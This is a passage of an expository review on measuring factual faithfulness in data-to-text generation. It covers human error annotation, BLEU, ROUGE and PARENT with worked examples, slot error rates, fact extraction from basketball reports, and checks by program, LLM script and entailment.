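This annotation cost about 50 cents per text, compared with $30 for the basketball stories. Price alone does not explain the difference in agreement, because the texts covered other subjects and Thomson and Reiter calculated kappa for the categories rather than the overlap of the marks. They also had three people annotate every story and resolved many differences by hand. But passing a qualification test clearly does not make one crowdworker's marks a gold standard, and a detector that disagrees with those marks may well be right.

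### Missing reports and unrepeatable experiments

Few researchers have published error lists of any kind. Van Miltenburg and colleagues set out to compile a general catalogue of errors from the papers of a conference series on language generation, but gave up because the papers described too few. In the proceedings for 2010, 2015 and 2020, they found 71 papers that presented a system and its output. Five of these contained an error analysis, none from 2010 and four from 2020, and 42 did not mention any errors. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suspect that tight page limits and the ease of publishing without an error analysis discourage researchers from including one. They recommend that annotators not know which system wrote a text, that two people annotate at least part of the sample, and that authors report how often each type of error occurs.

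Human evaluations are also hard to repeat. The ReproHum project set out to rerun published experiments in several laboratories to see which features made the results stable. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that they began with 116 suitable papers, fewer than 5% of which gave enough public information to repeat the evaluation. In 59 papers, they could not tell how many people had taken part.

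The team wrote to the authors about all 116 papers and received replies for 39%. The replies gave enough detail to continue for only 20 papers. The most common reason was that the author had left the post, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. The team chose six experiments and found errors or design flaws in five of them. It had planned to compare a new run of each experiment with the original result, but decided instead to correct and standardise each experiment, run it twice and compare the two new runs.

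Belz and colleagues point out that we can't know how reliable automatic measures are if we test them against human evaluations whose own reliability is unknown. However, 26 of the 28 experiments they examined in detail asked for subjective judgements, so their results are less informative about annotators who check facts against a record.

Thomson and Reiter's work is easier to check than most because they published their materials and annotated stories. When they annotated the 21 stories themselves, their marks were quite similar to the workers'. But the larger set of 90 stories relies on the same three workers, so any misunderstanding they shared could affect the whole set.

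In *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, Shimorina and Belz (2021) propose a standard form for recording the details of an experiment, with multiple-choice questions where possible. A complete form would let others repeat the experiment but would not prevent mistakes while it is running. In *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, Thomson and Belz (2024) blame many such mistakes on steps done by hand and want to automate as many of these steps as is practical.

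## Why is similarity to a human-written text a poor test?

A developer who changes a system every day cannot pay $30 per text to have someone mark the errors in it. Developers usually use a program instead, which compares each generated text with a reference text and counts the words they share. Earlier studies found that these scores agree poorly with human judgements, but Schmidtová and colleagues note that most researchers still rely on them.

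### How BLEU and ROUGE work

BLEU comes from machine translation, where Papineni (2002) assumed that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional one, and measured closeness by shared word sequences. The program calculates what share of the single words in the generated text also occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A text shorter than the reference loses part of its score, because a system could otherwise score well by writing only a few words that are likely to be in the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

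*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) proposed similar measures for summaries that put more weight on recall, the share of the reference that the summary reproduces. One version finds the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

BLEU and ROUGE compare the generated text only with the human-written reference, so they can test faithfulness to the source data only as well as the reference represents that data.

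### A wrong band with a high score

*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with Michael Dahlquist, whose Wikipedia fact box gives his dates, birthplace (Seattle, Washington) and occupation (drummer). The reference text describes him as a drummer in "the Seattle band Silkworm", a band the box does not mention. Dhingra and colleagues wrote three possible outputs, which all give his name and dates, state that he "was a drummer", and differ only in how they end. The last column shows PARENT, the measure the paper proposes.

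| Ending | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| (nothing more) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The Grateful Dead text is false, yet it has the highest BLEU score. It has 23 words, counting punctuation marks, and 20 of them occur in the reference. The reference also contains 17 of its 22 word pairs, 16 of its 21 three-word sequences and 15 of its 20 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these four shares is 0.79. For the Seattle text, the shares are 18/21, 15/20, 14/19 and 13/18, with a mean of 0.76, and its score drops by another 0.03 because it is one word shorter than the reference. The false text scores higher mainly because it includes "in the" and "band".

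BLEU also gives low scores to correct texts that are worded differently from the references. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the references call Austrian German "the language" of Austria. GPT-5 mini wrote "Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria", which shares few word sequences with the references.

### References that do not match their data

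A reference is divergent if it contains information that the data lack, as the Dahlquist reference does. Dhingra and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each reference in a sample from WikiBio. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained something that a reader could not infer from the fact box. The workers often disagreed about what a reader could infer (Fleiss' kappa was 0.30), so the figure is approximate.

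Divergence is common in WikiBio because nobody wrote the biographies from the fact boxes. The same is true of the basketball reports in ROTOWIRE. Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, could not trace about 40% of their content to the game's statistics. In a sample of 30 reports, 44% of the untraceable statements were about history, such as a player's recent games or career best, and 21% were about the schedule. The rest described moments in the game, combined several players' figures or drew conclusions from them. A system may raise its BLEU score by inventing the next fixture, because the sportswriter probably mentioned a fixture too.

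People who write references directly from the data also make mistakes. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) reports that up to 40% of the E2E restaurant data has references that omit or add information. For example, the data places the coffee shop Cotto by the river, with prices below £20, but one reference puts it in the city centre and omits the price. BLEU can count a match with any of the references for the same input, so a system that also put Cotto in the city centre would receive credit for the phrase.

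Dušek and colleagues tested the effect of these mistakes. They wrote a script that recognised the attributes in each reference, then corrected the data to match the text. They trained a neural system, TGen, on the original pairs and again on the corrected ones, and counted the values it added, left out or got wrong. On the original test set, these errors fell from 4.27% of the required values to 0.12%, while BLEU fell from 66.4 to 66.2. Judged by BLEU alone, the correction made the system slightly worse. The improvement was real, since a manual check of 400 outputs found only two mistakes by the script.

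BLEU did rise when errors fell by a larger amount. The error rate of a simpler version of TGen, which doesn't rerank candidate sentences, fell from 15.9% to 1.0%, and its BLEU score rose by 2.5 points. Most of the errors were omissions, which shorten a text and remove words it could share with the reference.

When a system learns to leave out invented content, its BLEU score can fall sharply. In *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) trained one model on a random 5% of a collection of Wikipedia biographies, and another on the 5% whose references had the fewest names, dates and other entities that were not in the table. The model trained on the cleaner references produced 1.8 unsupported entities per 100 words instead of 9.4, and covered the table equally well. But its BLEU score was 11.8, compared with 26.8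 for the other model, partly because its texts were shorter.

### How ToTTo's annotators revised the references

Parikh and colleagues tried to remove the divergence from ToTTo at the source. Their program searched Wikipedia for sentences that seemed to describe a table, for example because they shared an unusual number or three cells from one row. An annotator then revised each sentence:

1. Highlight the cells that support the sentence, and discard the example if there are none.
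2. Delete every phrase that the table and its titles do not support.
3. Replace a pronoun or other unclear phrase with a name.
4. Repair the grammar, which a second group of annotators then checks.

One sentence said that "she" won a German under-23 title and then "was selected to run" at the 1995 World Championships, individually and in the relay. The table listed her results at the championships but not the German title or the selection. The annotators deleted both, replaced "she" with "Gabriele Becker" and wrote that she "competed" there.

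Deletion changed 85% of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 words to 15.9. Judges later assessed the finished references as if a system had written them and found 93.6% faithful, compared with 76.2% of the best system's sentences.

Cleaner references make BLEU fairer, but it still penalizes correct text that is worded differently. Annotators who independently revised the same sentence reached an average BLEU score of only 69 against each other. BLEU can also miss factual errors. One system wrote that the 1956 motorcycle season had "eight" grand prix races instead of "six", in a sentence otherwise nearly identical to the reference. Parikh and colleagues warn that such an error barely lowers a BLEU score, and that their own leaderboard is not a definitive measure of performance.

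### How PARENT uses the table

Many datasets have no revised references, so Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT to compare a text with both its reference and its table. The name stands for "Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table". An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and it is entailed if a reader could reasonably infer it from the table.

**Entailment weight.** The program first estimates how well the table supports each word sequence g. In the simplest version, the weight is the share of its words that occur anywhere in the table:

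w(g) = number of words in g that occur in the table / number of words in g

For Dahlquist, "Seattle" has a weight of 1, "from Seattle" has 0.5 and "Grateful Dead" has 0. Another version estimates the weight from how often words in the training texts appear with words in their tables, so it can learn some paraphrases.

**Entailed precision** is the average credit given to the word sequences in the generated text. A sequence gets a credit of 1 if it occurs in the reference and w(g) if it does not. As in BLEU, the program calculates this average separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, then takes the geometric mean. "Seattle, Washington" therefore gets credit even where the reference lacks it.

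To measure recall against the reference, the program calculates what share of the reference's sequences the text reproduces, counting each sequence by its weight. The word "Silkworm" has a weight of 0, so leaving it out doesn't lower the text's recall.

To measure recall against the table, the program finds what share of the words in each record's value occur in the text in the same order, then averages these shares over all records.

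**Combination.** A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two kinds of recall:

recall = (recall against reference)^(1−λ) × (recall against table)^λ

PARENT = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers can tune λ on human ratings. Without ratings, Dhingra and colleagues set 1 − λ to the share of the table that the reference covers, so a reference that leaves out most of the table has little influence.

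Suppose the reference for the Copper Kettle is "Copper Kettle is a cheap child-friendly restaurant", and a program writes "Copper Kettle is a cheap Italian restaurant". For simplicity, this calculation uses only single words. Six of the program's seven words are in the reference, and the seventh, "Italian", is in the table, so precision is 1. The program used all four reference words that the table supports ("Copper", "Kettle", "cheap" and "restaurant"), so recall against the reference is also 1. It expressed three of the table's four records, leaving out the riverside, so recall against the table is 0.75. The reference covers two of the four records, so λ is 0.5.

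recall = √(1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.87

PARENT = 2 × 1 × 0.87 / (1 + 0.87) ≈ 0.93

If the program writes "French" instead of "Italian", precision falls to 6/7, recall against the table falls to 0.5, and the score drops to 0.77. A measure that only compared single words with the reference would give both texts 6/7.

### How well PARENT matches human choices

Dhingra and colleagues tested the PARENT metric on 16 models that wrote biographies from 1,100 WikiBio fact boxes. About 500 crowd workers made 8,800 choices between pairs of texts, judging how natural, faithful and informative they were. They were told to mark a text down for any information that wasn't in the fact box, even if it was true. The workers preferred texts from the best type of neural system to the real Wikipedia sentences, which suggests that those sentences are unsuitable as reference texts.

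The researchers turned the choices into a score for each model and calculated how closely each automatic measure correlated with it. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative correlation means the measure tends to give worse models higher scores.

| Measure | Four types of system | 13 settings of one network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 | −0.03 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
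| BLEU with table values as extra references | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Facts extracted from the text and compared with the table | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| PARENT, word matching | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Developers often use automatic scores to choose between settings of the same network, and choosing by ROUGE would have led them to worse ones. PARENT clearly did better here, though a correlation across only four systems could easily change. Most of the gain came from its use of the table. The average correlation fell to 0.17 without the entailment weights and to 0.33 without recall against the table.

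PARENT's advantage was smaller on WebNLG, where people had written the references from the data. The version of PARENT that learns from training pairs had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings of whether a text matched the meaning of its input, compared with 0.78 for BLEU and 0.86 for CIDEr, another measure based on references.

These correlations are for averages over many texts. When Dhingra and colleagues tested the metrics on pairs of individual texts, PARENT predicted which one workers preferred only about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for chance. The workers' choices also reflected style and completeness, so even a perfect correlation would not mean that PARENT measures faithfulness alone.

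### What PARENT misses

The word-matching version does not check how the words relate to each other. Dahlquist died in Skokie, Illinois, but a text saying he was born there would get nearly full credit for the claim, because "born", "Skokie" and "Illinois" all occur in the fact box. It also does no arithmetic, so a correct winning margin gets no credit unless the table or the reference includes it. A correct paraphrase can also lose credit if its words appear in neither.

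*Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation* (Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) found that word matching is a weak test of consistency even without a reference. The study used 29 measures to compare two sets of 100 texts directly with their input data. No word-overlap measure had a correlation above 0.40 with human ratings of consistency, while the best measure, which uses a trained language model, reached 0.73. However, on the hotel highlights of Schmidtová and colleagues, which differed from the data that trained measures had learned from, simple measures such as word overlap outperformed most trained ones.

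PARENT also gives full credit for words the table does not support if they are in the reference. When it counts only single words, "Copper Kettle is a cheap restaurant" and "Copper Kettle is a cheap child-friendly restaurant" both score 0.83, although the table does not support "child-friendly". When it also counts longer sequences, the unfaithful text scores higher because it matches the reference exactly.

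Dhingra and colleagues accepted this risk because they thought a system was very unlikely to write "Silkworm" if the table did not contain it. That assumption is weaker for a model trained on Wikipedia. Parikh and colleagues noticed that one of their models had been trained on the articles from which ToTTo's test sentences came. A version they trained only on books scored almost the same, so they found no sign that the overlap had helped. But a model can make common additions, such as "family-friendly" or a team's next game, without remembering a particular article.

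### Similarity and faithfulness in newer systems

*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, October 2026) measured similarity and faithfulness separately on 500 ToTTo examples. It measured faithfulness with an entailment model, a separate network that estimates whether the table supports the text. Diffusion models start with a masked text and fill in the words over several rounds, whereas autoregressive models such as GPT-2 write from left to right.

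The table shows results for LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion model, with different numbers of worked examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned version was trained further on 5,000 ToTTo pairs.

| Version of LLaDA | Examples in the prompt | BLEU | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 |
| Original | 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 |
| Original | 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 12.1 | 0.73 |
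| Fine-tuned | 1 | 24.2 | 0.36 |

As the texts became more like the references, the table supported them less. The version with the highest BLEU score in the study had less than half the entailment score of the original model without examples. The researchers also hand-labelled 30 texts from each model, generated with three examples in the prompt. They found 47% of the original LLaDA's texts faithful and 27% of the fine-tuned version's, although the fine-tuned version had the higher BLEU score. With so few texts, the difference in faithfulness could be due to chance.

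The experiment may have created part of the conflict by keeping only the highlighted cells of each table. Parikh and colleagues found that 82% of a sample of ToTTo sentences also depend on the page title. One input gives only a year, the film *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn, while its reference names the actress, Alma Jodorowsky. A model faithful to that input could not have produced her name. LLaDA supplied Maisie Williams, and the fine-tuned version supplied Colin Hanks. Worked examples with the same gap would teach a model to add a name, which makes the sentence more like the reference but less faithful to the input. ToTTo's annotators had removed divergent references, but leaving out the page title would have brought them back.

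BLEU still separated very bad systems from better ones. With three examples, GPT-2 scored 2.9 and LLaDA scored 21.8, and none of GPT-2's 30 hand-labelled texts was faithful. GPT-2 often drifted to another subject, and for *Kids in Love* it described the population of a township.

Priyanka and colleagues compared stronger models on WebNLG, where the references match the data closely. T5-large, an older network they fine-tuned for the task, scored 58.6 on BLEU and 0.69 on PARENT. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a much larger general model given three examples in its prompt, scored 55.5 and 0.67. The researchers then checked both models' texts for the same 110 inputs by hand. T5-large left out at least one fact in 11 texts, and Nemotron did so in one. Ten of T5-large's texts contained contradictions or garbled names and values, compared with none of Nemotron's. Nemotron added plausible but unsupported details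 in nine texts, and T5-large did so in three.

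## Can a text be turned back into data and checked?

PARENT can confuse a birthplace with a place of death because it only matches words. A program can avoid this mistake by extracting the facts from a text and comparing them with the data. This is easiest for a one-sentence description of a restaurant.

### Slot error rate

Researchers often call each attribute in such data a slot. *Search and Learn* (2021) defines the slot error rate (SER) as

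SER = (added + missing + wrong values) / number of slots in the input

The Copper Kettle's table has four slots: type, food, price range and area.

| Text | Added | Missing | Wrong | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Copper Kettle is a cheap Italian restaurant by the river. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| The Copper Kettle is an expensive Italian restaurant in the riverside area. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| The Copper Kettle is a cheap, family-friendly Italian restaurant in the riverside area. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
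| The Copper Kettle is a restaurant. | 0 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| The Copper Kettle is an expensive, family-friendly French pub in the city centre with a low customer rating. | 2 | 0 | 4 | 150% |

*Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG* (2019) notes that the error rate can exceed one when a text has more errors than the table has slots, as the last text does. The paper also counts repeated attributes as errors, so rates from different papers are not always comparable.

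The error rate counts omissions and inventions equally. "The Copper Kettle is a restaurant" is true, but its error rate is three times that of the text with the wrong price. Measuring false statements therefore requires separate counts of missing, added and wrong values. When Dušek and colleagues checked a sample of TGen's restaurant descriptions by hand, they found missing values but no added or wrong ones.

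To count the errors automatically, developers write a script with a list of phrases for each value, such as "riverside" and "by the river". This is practical for the restaurant data, which have few attributes, most with only a few possible values. The script that Dušek and colleagues used to clean these data made almost no mistakes. *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) describes a similar script for three datasets. It took dozens of hours to write and identified errors about as well as people did.

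A script detects only what its author thought of. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) compared a script for the restaurant data with an entailment model. The two methods agreed on over 90% of the texts, but the researchers examined 100 disagreements and judged the entailment model correct in 45. The script missed the invented phrase "with full service", for instance, because no slot covers service. Some of its patterns were also too broad, and it lacked others that it needed.

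Developers can also use such a script to improve a system. Slug, which won the restaurant competition, used one to rank its candidate sentences. If developers then use the same script to measure the error rate, the result will be too low, because the script will miss the same kinds of mistakes both times.

SER also counts every omitted slot as an error, so a basketball report that correctly stated 30 of the game's 628 records would have an SER of 95%.

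### Extracting facts from a match report

Wiseman and colleagues designed their extraction program for these longer reports. It processes each sentence in four steps:

1. Find the names of players, teams and cities, and all the numbers, whether in digits or in words.
2. Pair every name with every number in the sentence.
3. Predict how the two are related, using 39 record types such as points and rebounds, or "none".
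4. Look up the resulting fact in the game's records.

For example, "Gasol scored 18 points for the Grizzlies, and Isaiah Thomas added 15" has three names and two numbers, which make six pairs. A perfect extractor would label Gasol–18 and Thomas–15 as points and the other four pairs as "none". Both facts match the records, so the sentence scores 100%, even though it wrongly suggests that Thomas played for the Grizzlies.

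Nobody had to label sentences to train the extractor. For each pair in the sportswriters' reports, a program searched the records for the same name and number and used the record's type as the label. Sometimes several types fit. In one game, Thabo Sefolosha had five assists, five rebounds and five successful shots, so "Sefolosha" and "five" match three records. The training formula accepts any of them:

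loss = −Σ log Σ P(type | name, number)

The outer sum runs over all pairs, and the inner sum runs over the types that the records allow for that pair.

Wiseman and colleagues calculated three measures from the extracted facts:

- **Relation generation** is the share of the extracted facts that are in the game's records, reported together with their number. It estimates content precision.
- **Content selection** compares the extracted facts with those extracted from the sportswriter's report. Its precision is the share of the system's facts that the sportswriter also used, and its recall is the share of the sportswriter's facts that the system used.
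- **Content ordering** compares the order of the two lists. It counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbours needed to turn one list into the other, and is scaled so that identical lists score 100%.

Suppose a sportswriter gives the points of Conley (24), Gasol (18) and Thomas (15), in that order. A system gives 18 for Gasol, 24 for Conley, 91 for the Suns and 19 for Thomas. Only the figure for Thomas is wrong, so relation generation is 75%. Two of the system's four facts are among the sportswriter's three, so content selection has a precision of 50% and a recall of 67%. The Suns' 91 points lower that precision even though the figure is correct, because the sportswriter left it out. Turning one list into the other takes three edits, and the longer list has four items, so content ordering is 1 − 3/4, or 25%.

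The template system shows why the measures need to be separate. Its reports contained about 50 extracted facts each, nearly all correct, but only 18% were facts the sportswriter had chosen. The best neural system's reports contained about 13 facts each, of which 71% were correct and 22% appeared in the sportswriter's report. Neither content selection nor content ordering seemed to correlate with BLEU.

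### How the extractor's misses affect the score

Relation generation covers only statements that fit the record types. Of the 12 errors Thomson and Reiter marked in their sample report, only the one in the Grizzlies' number of losses concerns a figure the records store directly. The wrong weekday, venue and next opponent don't involve statistics. The half-time scores are statistics, but the records list points by quarter, so even the correct scores of 46 and 52 would fail the lookup.

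The extractor also misses about 40% of the facts it should find. These misses would have little effect on measured precision if they affected true and false claims equally. Suppose a report has 20 true claims and 10 false ones, so its content precision is 67%. If the extractor finds 12 of the true claims and six of the false ones, the measured precision is still 67%. But if the false claims tend to be in oddly worded sentences and the extractor finds only three of them, the measured precision rises to 80%.

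A bug in the evaluation code provided a test of this problem. In *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018) found that the code had been ignoring numbers written as words, such as "seven rebounds". They fixed the bug and retrained the extractor, which then recovered about 80% of the facts with 94% accuracy. The table gives results for Wiseman and colleagues' best system and for two versions of a new system that plans its content first. The two versions differ in how they copy values from the records.

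| System | Facts per report, before | Facts per report, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman and colleagues | 16.8 | 23.7 | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| New system, joint copying | 26.1 | 34.1 | 90.7% | 87.2% |
| New system, conditional copying | 25.4 | 34.3 | 88.3% | 87.5% |

After the correction, the extractor found 41% more facts in the same texts from the older system. That system's precision barely changed, and the new system remained well ahead. However, of the new system's two versions, joint copying went from leading by 2.4 percentage points to trailing by 0.3. The measure can separate systems that differ greatly, but a lead of two points may come from the extractor.

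### Biographies have no fixed list of facts

The basketball extractor relies on every game having the same types of record and on names in the text matching names in the database. Wikipedia biographies meet neither condition. For example, a drummer's fact box has different attributes from a swimmer's.

Dhingra and colleagues trained a network to read the opening sentence of a biography and write out the biography's entire fact box. Only 42.8% of the entries it wrote were correct, and it recovered 31.0% of the real entries, for an F-score of 35.1%.

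Part of the problem was the training data. The sentence about Dahlquist and the band Silkworm does not mention his place of death, but the network was trained to produce "Skokie, Illinois" because the box contained it. Such pairs taught the network to invent entries. The score also required exact matches, so a correct value in different words counted as an error.

An extractor this weak cannot show whether a particular biography is accurate. It could still help rank systems, because many of its mistakes averaged out across texts, and its comparison with the table correlated fairly well with human choices. That correlation may be slightly inflated, since four of the 13 network settings that people judged had used the same extractor to choose among candidate sentences. When Dhingra and colleagues compared the extracted facts with those from the reference text instead of the table, the correlation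 across the 13 settings was −0.60, so this comparison, known as content selection, is a poor guide when the references diverge from their data.

### Claims that no cell contains

Even a perfect extractor would struggle with the following table, an example from *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

| Nation | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
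| Canada | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mexico | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Colombia | 1 | 3 | 0 |

"Canada obtained 3 gold medals" can be checked with a simple lookup. "Canada obtained the most gold medals" is also true, but it does not fit the pattern of a name, an attribute and a value, so the extractor finds nothing to check. In "Colombia has 4 medals in total", the extractor finds a fact but cannot match it with any cell, so it rejects a true statement.

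To check such statements, a program has to translate them into calculations. The total becomes "add Colombia's gold, silver and bronze medals and compare the result with 4". The superlative becomes "find the row with the most gold medals and compare its nation with Canada". The program can then run either calculation on the table and return true or false.

Chen and colleagues built a parser that translates a sentence into a program in three stages. It first finds the words and numbers in the sentence that correspond to the table. It then combines them with operations such as count, maximum and difference to produce many candidate programs. Finally, a trained model ranks the candidates by how well they match the sentence, and the parser executes the top one. Parsing-based accuracy is the share of a system's sentences for which this program returns true.

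The researchers had no correct programs to train the ranking model on, so they took true sentences and labeled every candidate that returned true as a good translation and those that returned false as bad ones. These labels are rough because a program can return true for the wrong reason. For example, a program that checks only whether Canada won more gold medals than Mexico would return true for "Canada obtained the most gold medals".

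Chen and colleagues tested the parser on true sentences and on false versions that people had made by changing as few words as possible, for example from "more" to "less". It classified 60% of the sentences correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They concluded that its scores could not reliably show how many sentences were true, though they thought the scores could help compare systems.

A simple calculation shows how far off the scores can be. Human judges found slightly over 20% of the best system's sentences fully correct. If a checker is right 60% of the time about both true and false sentences, it will accept 60% of the 20% that are true and 40% of the 80% that are false:

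0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44

The highest parsing-based accuracy among these researchers' systems was in fact about 45%.

Parsing-based accuracy also proved unreliable for comparing systems. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *PLoG*, gave the language model BART extra training in writing logical programs from tables. The share of its sentences that judges rated correct rose from 49.5% to 67.5%, but parsing-based accuracy rose only from 49.6% to 50.5%. Liu and colleagues found that the parser often chose programs unrelated to the sentence.

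Some sentences have more than one correct translation into a program. In an example from the same paper, "Alice was the first player that achieved champion in 2010" could mean that Alice won the first title of 2010 or that she became the first champion ever, in 2010. Each reading translates to a different program, and one reading may be true while the other is false.

*Logic2Text* (2020) pairs 10,753 descriptions with the programs they express, so the program does not have to be guessed from the text. A system that starts from such a program can check the fact before writing the sentence, though it can still word the fact wrongly.

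### From a sentence to a verdict

Language models can now write the programs themselves. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 create 100 tables of 15 rows each, on subjects such as health and farming. Four other language models each wrote 20 statements per table, using words such as "all", "most" and "no". Each model then wrote a Python script to check its own statements. For this step it received the column names but not the values, so it could not fit the script to the answers.

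One table lists patients, and one of the statements about it is "Most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200 mg/dL". "Most" normally means more than half. If R is the set of patients older than 60 and S is the set with cholesterol above 200, the statement is true when

|R ∩ S| > ½ |R|

where the bars stand for the number of patients in a set. In simplified Python, the check is:

```
older = table[table.age > 60]
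high = older[older.cholesterol > 200]
verdict = len(high) > len(older) / 2
```

The first line selects six patients, with cholesterol levels of 223, 198, 245, 179, 178 and 233. The second line keeps the three whose level is above 200. Three is not more than half of six, so the verdict is false.

The calculation is easy to get right, but the verdict also depends on how the program interprets the sentence.

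| Interpretation | Patients who fit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the patients older than 60 | 3 of 6 | False |
| At least half of the patients older than 60 | 3 of 6 | True |
| All patients older than 60 | 3 of 6 | False |
| More than half of all patients | 8 of 15 | True |

Only the first interpretation is right. The second misreads "most", and the fourth leaves out the age limit. The third happens to give the correct verdict, so a test that compares only verdicts would not reveal its mistake.

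Claims about trends can also be ambiguous, so the evaluator has to choose how to test them. Another table in the work of Chen and colleagues gives the attendance at six of Fulham's matches in early 2002: 9,921, then 11,894, 7,563, 8,766, 24,811 and 36,147. "Attendance rose during this period" is true if the program compares the first match with the last, but false if every crowd has to be larger than the one before.

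### A wrong claim or a wrong program?

When a program written to check a claim returns "false", either the claim is wrong or the program does not express it correctly. Running the program again cannot distinguish the two, because a program that misstates the claim will also return "false" every time.

To measure how often this happened, Eida and colleagues themselves judged each model's statements for 30 tables. Their verdicts matched the scripts' in 91.2% of cases. Of the 211 disagreements, 172 were true statements that a script had rejected, and 39 were false statements that a script had accepted. The percentages they report for each model imply the following counts, out of 600 statements per model.

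| Model | Agreement with people | Statements rejected | Rejected but true | Accepted but false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 320 | 90 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.7% | 190 | 46 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96.0% | 66 | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 97.5% | 34 | 14 | 1 |

Together, the scripts found 438 of the 477 false statements, a detection recall of 92%. Their detection precision was 72%, since 438 of their 610 rejections were justified. For the strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, detection precision was only 59%, despite the 97.5% agreement. The model wrote so few false statements that a handful of faulty checks made up a large share of the rejections. Evaluators using such scripts should therefore have someone review the rejected statements before calling them errors. The accepted statements need less attention, since only about 2% were false.

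Many of the faulty checks came from the smallest model. One of its scripts treated "most" as "all" and rejected "Most employees have a performance rating of 4.0 or higher" because a single employee had 3.8. Another checked whether at least one corn farm used less than 645 kg of fertiliser. It found one that used 611 kg, but listed it as a violation and returned "false". In at least eight cases, a script reported that no row broke the rule but still rejected the statement.

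The results exclude tables for which a model failed to finish its statements or produce a working script, which left only 78 of the 100 tables for GPT-OSS 20B. The tables were also small and tidy, so the scripts did not have to handle missing values or inconsistent names.

A reader can catch a wrong interpretation if the checker shows how it reached its verdict. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that search several databases and report the exact queries behind each verdict in SQL, a database language. The system judged 94.3% of claims correctly on TabFact, the collection of statements about Wikipedia tables from which Chen and colleagues took their sentences. The queries help only readers who know SQL, but they could spot a missing age limit at once.

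### When the data cannot settle the claim

A program that returns only true or false cannot mark a statement as unsupported. If it checks a claim about the Suns' next opponent against a basketball table that doesn't list one, it may return "false" even though the table doesn't contradict the claim.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Eida and colleagues told one model to check "if A, then B" statements by looking for rows that satisfy A but not B, and to return true if there are none. The oldest patient in their table is 76, so this method counts "If a patient is over 80, they smoke" as true. This is correct in formal logic, but a reader would take the sentence to describe actual patients.

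Newer checkers therefore add a third verdict. The instructions in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) let a language model check a claim in short steps of SQL or Python, then answer "supported", "refuted" or "not verifiable". *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) instructs its checker never to answer "refute" merely because the table lacks the relevant figures.

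Models do not always use the third verdict when they should. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on claims about 80 real databases, where the evidence can involve millions of records. A model cannot read that much data directly, so it has to write queries. More than half of the models scored below 55%, and both commercial and open models struggled to recognise when the data did not settle a claim.

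A checker's instructions can also cause it to miss additions. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* tells its checker not to "demand perfection" and to accept a claim whose main part is supported, even if a minor clause cannot be verified. This may be sensible for judging a politician's claim as a whole, but the same rule could lead a checker to accept "The Copper Kettle is a cheap, family-friendly Italian restaurant" when nothing in the table supports "family-friendly". To find that error, an evaluator has to split the sentence into separate claims and check each one.

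## Can entailment models and trained verifiers judge the match?

An entailment model estimates whether one text supports another, without the list of phrases that a script needs for every value or the calculation that a program needs for every claim. It is trained on pairs of sentences and gives each new pair a probability of entailment, of contradiction and of "neutral", which means that the first text does not show whether the second is true.

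### Entailment in both directions

*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) applies an existing entailment model to generated text without training it further. The model takes only sentences as input, so a template first turns each record into a sentence. For example, the record that places a pub called Blue Spice in the riverside area becomes "Blue Spice is located in the riverside." Most attributes have their own template, and a general one ("The area of Blue Spice is riverside") covers the rest.

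The test then runs in both directions:

1. To find additions, it joins the sentences for all the records and asks whether together they entail the generated text. If they do not, the text contains something the data do not support.
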